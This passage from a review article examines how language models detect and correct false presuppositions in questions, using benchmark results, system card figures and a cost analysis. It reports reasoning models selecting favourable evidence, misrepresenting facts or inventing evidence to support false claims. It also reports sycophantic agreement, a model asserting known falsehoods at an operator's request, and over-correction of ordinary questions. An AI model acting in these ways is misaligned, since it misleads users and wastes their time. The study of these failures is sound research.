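| GPT-4, single-hop | 60% | 89% |
| GPT-4, multi-hop | 67% | 66% |
| Llama-2, single-hop | 50% | 79% |
| Llama-2, multi-hop | 50% | 52% |

The gap is large only for single-hop questions. GPT-4 gave 89 acceptable answers to these, at most 50 of them to ordinary questions, so it must have answered at least 39 of the 50 questions with false assumptions acceptably. That is 78%, which is hard to reconcile with detection only ten points above chance. On multi-hop questions, the two percentages are almost the same, but the detection score is easier to reach, because random guessing would get half the detection questions right and produce very few acceptable answers.

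The researchers suggest that the wording of the detection task causes the difficulty. Asking whether the question about Kapoor and Aamir Khan contains a false assumption puts one question inside another. Models probably see far fewer nested questions in training than plain requests for information, and may have trouble examining the inner question instead of answering it. This would also explain why task decomposition helped so little, since it made the model do the harder task first.

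Their supporting evidence is that Flan-T5 answered "no" even when asked whether a given question was a question. But Flan-T5 said "no" to most things, so this doesn't show that nesting was the cause. The tiger example from FalseQA fits the hypothesis better, because the models succeeded when the researchers asked about the premise in an unnested question. But they may have succeeded because "Do tigers lay eggs?" identifies the assumption to check, whereas in the detection task the model must first find it. Asking "Are Ranbir Kapoor and Aamir Khan related?" would likewise remove both the nesting and the need to find the assumption. A fairer test of nesting would keep the assumption hidden and change only the form, for instance by asking the model to correct any mistake in the question.

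Whatever the cause, the results show that detection scores cannot fully replace answering scores. GPT-4 beat Llama-2 on both measures, so detection ranked these two models correctly. But detection did not show which questions were harder to answer, since GPT-4 scored higher on multi-hop questions than on other questions in detection and 23 points lower in answering.

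## Do current language models correct false assumptions, and at what cost?

Recent models correct most false assumptions about well-known subjects, even without special instructions. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the questions in (QA)² along with text from the web pages linked in the dataset. The model clearly identified and explained the false assumption in 85% of the questions that had one. On questions about cancer, again with source material, it did so only 40% of the time.

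### Does reasoning help?

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, which should give it a chance to notice a false assumption. Two large studies seem to have conflicting results on whether it does.

For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer directly. (QA)² and a few of the other datasets contain questions with false premises. In the rest, the model should abstain for other reasons, such as that nobody knows the answer or that the question leaves out essential information. For example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

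To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two ordinary models with versions of them that had further training in reasoning.

| Model | Correct answers | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

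The drops in abstention, of 20 and 28 percentage points, average to the 24% that Kirichenko and colleagues report. Both models often gave a definite answer even when their reasoning included doubts. When a math problem lacked a necessary fact, they sometimes made one up. The researchers suspect that training on problems with checkable answers pushes models toward answering every question.

False premises may be an exception. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained slightly less often than GPT-4o overall (66% versus 69%) but did better on (QA)² and on another set of questions with false premises. The two models may differ in more than reasoning, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one in the table.

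Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* that reasoning helps a little. They took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and turned each into five queries that assumed the claim with increasing strength. For the claim that Marie Curie discovered uranium, the mildest query would ask whether she did, and the strongest would demand an article, with citations, on how she did it. They tested six models on these queries with reasoning on and with it off, or at a minimum for GPT-5 Mini.

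Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level. These figures don't carry over directly to questions like those in (QA)². Queries at the two strongest levels ask for writing supporting the claim, so a model that produces a one-sided article may be following instructions rather than overlooking the error. A language model also wrote most of the queries, and the tested models date from 2025.

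The two studies' main findings can be reconciled because the studies reward different behavior. The right response to a false claim is to disagree, which means taking a definite position, while AbstentionBench mostly rewards holding back. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning made models more decisive, which helps with false claims but hurts when no definite answer is justified. Their data include a small test of this, since some of the claims were partly true and called for a neutral response. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on those claims fell from 25.7% to 7.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 18.5% to 5.0%, although two Qwen models improved slightly. The o1 result is also consistent with this explanation, because AbstentionBench counts pointing out a false premise as abstention, even though a model has to take a position to do it.

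The two studies also made different comparisons. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after reasoning training, whereas Sathyanathan and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in models that had already been trained to reason. If the training itself makes a model less likely to abstain, that effect would remain with reasoning switched off, and the second comparison would not detect it.

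Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two reasoning models supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the reasoning included expressions of uncertainty. Most of those responses went wrong because later reasoning steps built on a small factual error. In 43% of the 240, the reasoning selected favorable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% involved invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article or report.

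### False premises in Anthropic's system cards

AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of that card, Mythos Preview had an "honesty rate" of 80.0% on false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A higher rate means the model rejected more false premises. Claude Opus 4.7 pushed back on 77.2% of them, according to its own card.

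These scores are of little use for measuring progress over time. Anthropic included a false-premise test in its February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 but made the test harder before evaluating Mythos Preview, so the earlier results are not comparable. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists no false-premise test under honesty. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knows to be false when a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) asks for this and the harm seems low. But a model could resist such an instruction and still miss a false assumption in a question.

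Nor does a high rejection rate show how often a model objects to ordinary questions.

### The cost to ordinary questions

Wang and colleagues measured both how well models correct false assumptions and the downsides of trying to correct them. They used (QA)², CREPE, the single-hop part of Syn-(QA)², and Cancer-Myth, a set of physician-checked questions that a language model wrote from common myths about cancer. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models with methods ranging from a plain prompt to versions of the 2021 three-step pipeline.

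Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers from 1 to 5. For a question with a false assumption, 5 meant that the answer identified and explained the error, and 1 meant that it ignored or reinforced it. For an ordinary question, 5 meant a direct answer with no needless doubt, and 1 meant that the answer wrongly said the question contained a false assumption. This second scale doesn't measure correctness, so a confident wrong answer can score 5. Three graduate students rated a sample of the answers, and the researchers accepted Gemini as a substitute because its scores were close enough to the students'. They did not run this check on Cancer-Myth, which requires medical expertise.

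On (QA)², with source material provided, Gemini 3 Flash got full marks on 85% of the questions with false presuppositions and 99% of the ordinary ones using a plain prompt. With PreWoMe, Han and colleagues' method of listing the presuppositions and commenting on them before answering, the figures were 92% and 96%. Asking the model first whether the question contained a false assumption resulted in full marks on 90% of the questions with false presuppositions but only 18% of the ordinary ones. GPT-4 struggled with this detection task in 2024, and it still seems to be a poor first step toward an answer.

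The same pattern appeared across almost all models and datasets: whatever improved the handling of false presuppositions made ordinary answers worse. To find the cause, Wang and colleagues skipped the extraction step and gave the models correctly extracted presuppositions to judge true or false. These are some of the results on Syn-(QA)²:

| Model and evidence | False ones judged false | True ones judged true |
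|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 93.7% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no evidence | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, four passages | 95.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, four passages and reasoning | 95.7% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 95.0% | 44.3% |

The models were good at rejecting false assumptions mainly because they rejected so many assumptions overall. Reasoning made Gemini more likely to reject assumptions here, although in the study of claims it had made other models more likely to take a side. Verification was the weak point, as it was in the 2021 study, and the models often rejected presuppositions that they could not verify.

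Errors of this kind can add up. If a checker accepts each true presupposition with a probability of 76.3% and its errors are independent, it will accept all three in a question with three true presuppositions only 44% of the time. Better-known subjects seem to be easier. On (QA)², a three-step pipeline with Gemini as the checker still answered 93% of ordinary questions without needless doubt.

On Cancer-Myth, Gemini with web search accepted only 31% of the presuppositions labeled true, but some of the labels are questionable because the annotator extracted presuppositions from the ordinary questions without checking whether each was true. In one, a man says that his wife's oncologist strongly recommended ending her pregnancy after a breast cancer diagnosis, and asks about surrogacy agencies. The annotator recorded the presupposition that ending a pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer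 treatment. That is doubtful as a general statement, so a model that rejects it has not obviously made a mistake.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that, apart from Gemini's web search, the evidence came only from the datasets' own sources and Wikipedia. The open models might accept more true presuppositions if they had better evidence to check them against.

### What is a correction worth?

Most benchmarks contain far more false presuppositions than real conversations do. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated a score weighted by how often the two kinds of question occur. If F is a method's average grade on questions with false presuppositions and T is its average on ordinary ones, then

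weighted score = 0.13 × F + 0.87 × T

The 13% comes from their own count of questions that people had put to ChatGPT. Raising F by one point adds 0.13 to the score, and losing one point of T subtracts 0.87. A method that gains a point on false presuppositions therefore improves its score only if it loses less than 0.13 / 0.87, or about 0.15 points, on ordinary questions. By the same ratio, PreWoMe's gain of seven percentage points in full marks on (QA)² would offset a loss of about one point on ordinary questions, but it lost three.

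Wang and colleagues conclude that, by this score, the plain prompt is the best method. Their detailed results include at least one close contest, however. They used a program called GEPA to rewrite Gemini's instructions repeatedly and keep the versions that scored best. Averaging their published grades for Cancer-Myth over the four evidence settings gives the following:

| Instructions | False presuppositions (F) | Ordinary questions (T) | Weighted score |
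|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2.39 | 4.99 | 4.65 |
| Tuned on false presuppositions only | 4.81 | 2.88 | 3.13 |
| Tuned on both kinds of question | 3.12 | 4.88 | 4.65 |

Tuning only on questions with false presuppositions produced a model that corrected nearly everyone, including people who had made no mistake. Tuning on both kinds of question raised scores by 0.73 points on questions with false presuppositions and lowered them by 0.11 on the rest. These changes almost exactly cancel out when 13% of questions contain false presuppositions. If the rate were higher, the tuned instructions would score better overall. At 25%, they would score 4.44, against 4.34 without tuning. Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in medicine and law, where many people asking questions lack specialist knowledge, and they recommend estimating the rate separately for such fields.

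The formula also gives equal weight to a point on either scale. That is reasonable for trivia, but for questions about cancer, leaving a patient's false belief in place could do much more harm than an unnecessary objection. If a point of F were worth three points of T, a method could lose up to 0.45 points on ordinary questions for each point of F it gained and still break even.

### How common are false assumptions?

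The permitted loss per point depends on the 13% figure, which is a rough estimate. One researcher went through randomly chosen messages ending in a question mark from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, until 100 had a label. Sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 8% to 21%, so the permitted loss could range from 0.09 to 0.27 per point.

The labels are uncertain too. A second annotator agreed on 85% of the questions, leaving about 15 disagreements in a sample with only about 13 false presuppositions. Two people who each marked a random 13% of the questions as having false presuppositions would agree on about 77% of the sample. The researcher also discarded questions that required specialist knowledge to judge, and these may contain false assumptions more often than the rest.

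Other estimates cover different kinds of question and use different definitions:

| Questions | What the estimate counts | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | False presuppositions | 13% |
| Reddit questions in CREPE | False presuppositions, judged from the top comment | 25% |
| Natural Questions, by CREPE's definition | False presuppositions | Under 5% |
| Natural Questions, from the 2021 study | Presuppositions that one Wikipedia page did not support | About 11% |

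Wang and colleagues list Kim and colleagues' result as 21%, next to CREPE's 25%, but the 21% is a share of the unanswerable questions only. Annotators rejected or found no answer for 51% of the questions in Natural Questions, so the share of all questions is about 11% (21% of 51%). The 11% still includes questions whose presuppositions are unsupported but true.

The filtering of the Google queries may explain only part of the gap between Reddit and Google. People come to the Reddit forum because something puzzles them, and a mistaken belief is often the cause. A chatbot receives both kinds of question, so a rate between the two is plausible.

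### Why do models accept assumptions they could reject?

Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) connect models' failure to challenge harmful beliefs with accommodation, which also leads people to miss false presuppositions. They pair accommodation with "epistemic vigilance", the care a listener takes in deciding whether to believe what someone says. On this kind of account, a model may know enough to reject an assumption but still accept it because the user presented it as background.

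Wang and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Without outside evidence, Gemini 3 Flash fully corrected only 29% of the false presuppositions in Cancer-Myth when it simply answered the questions. When the researchers showed it the presuppositions as separate statements, it labeled 93% of them false. But it also labeled 67% of the true ones false, so much of the 93% may reflect a general tendency to label statements false. Syn-(QA)² gives better evidence, since Gemini accepted 74% of the true presuppositions there. It fully corrected 76% of the false ones when answering and rejected 92% when checking them separately. This gap is smaller, but it is harder to attribute to the same tendency.

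Sathyanathan and colleagues found that models' agreement with a claim rose steadily as users took it more firmly for granted. Accommodation would also predict this rise. Their own explanation, that a model may treat agreement as what the user wants, is closer to sycophancy. Their queries can't separate the two explanations, because the stronger queries both push the claim further into the background and make the user's wishes clearer. Varying these one at a time would show which matters more.
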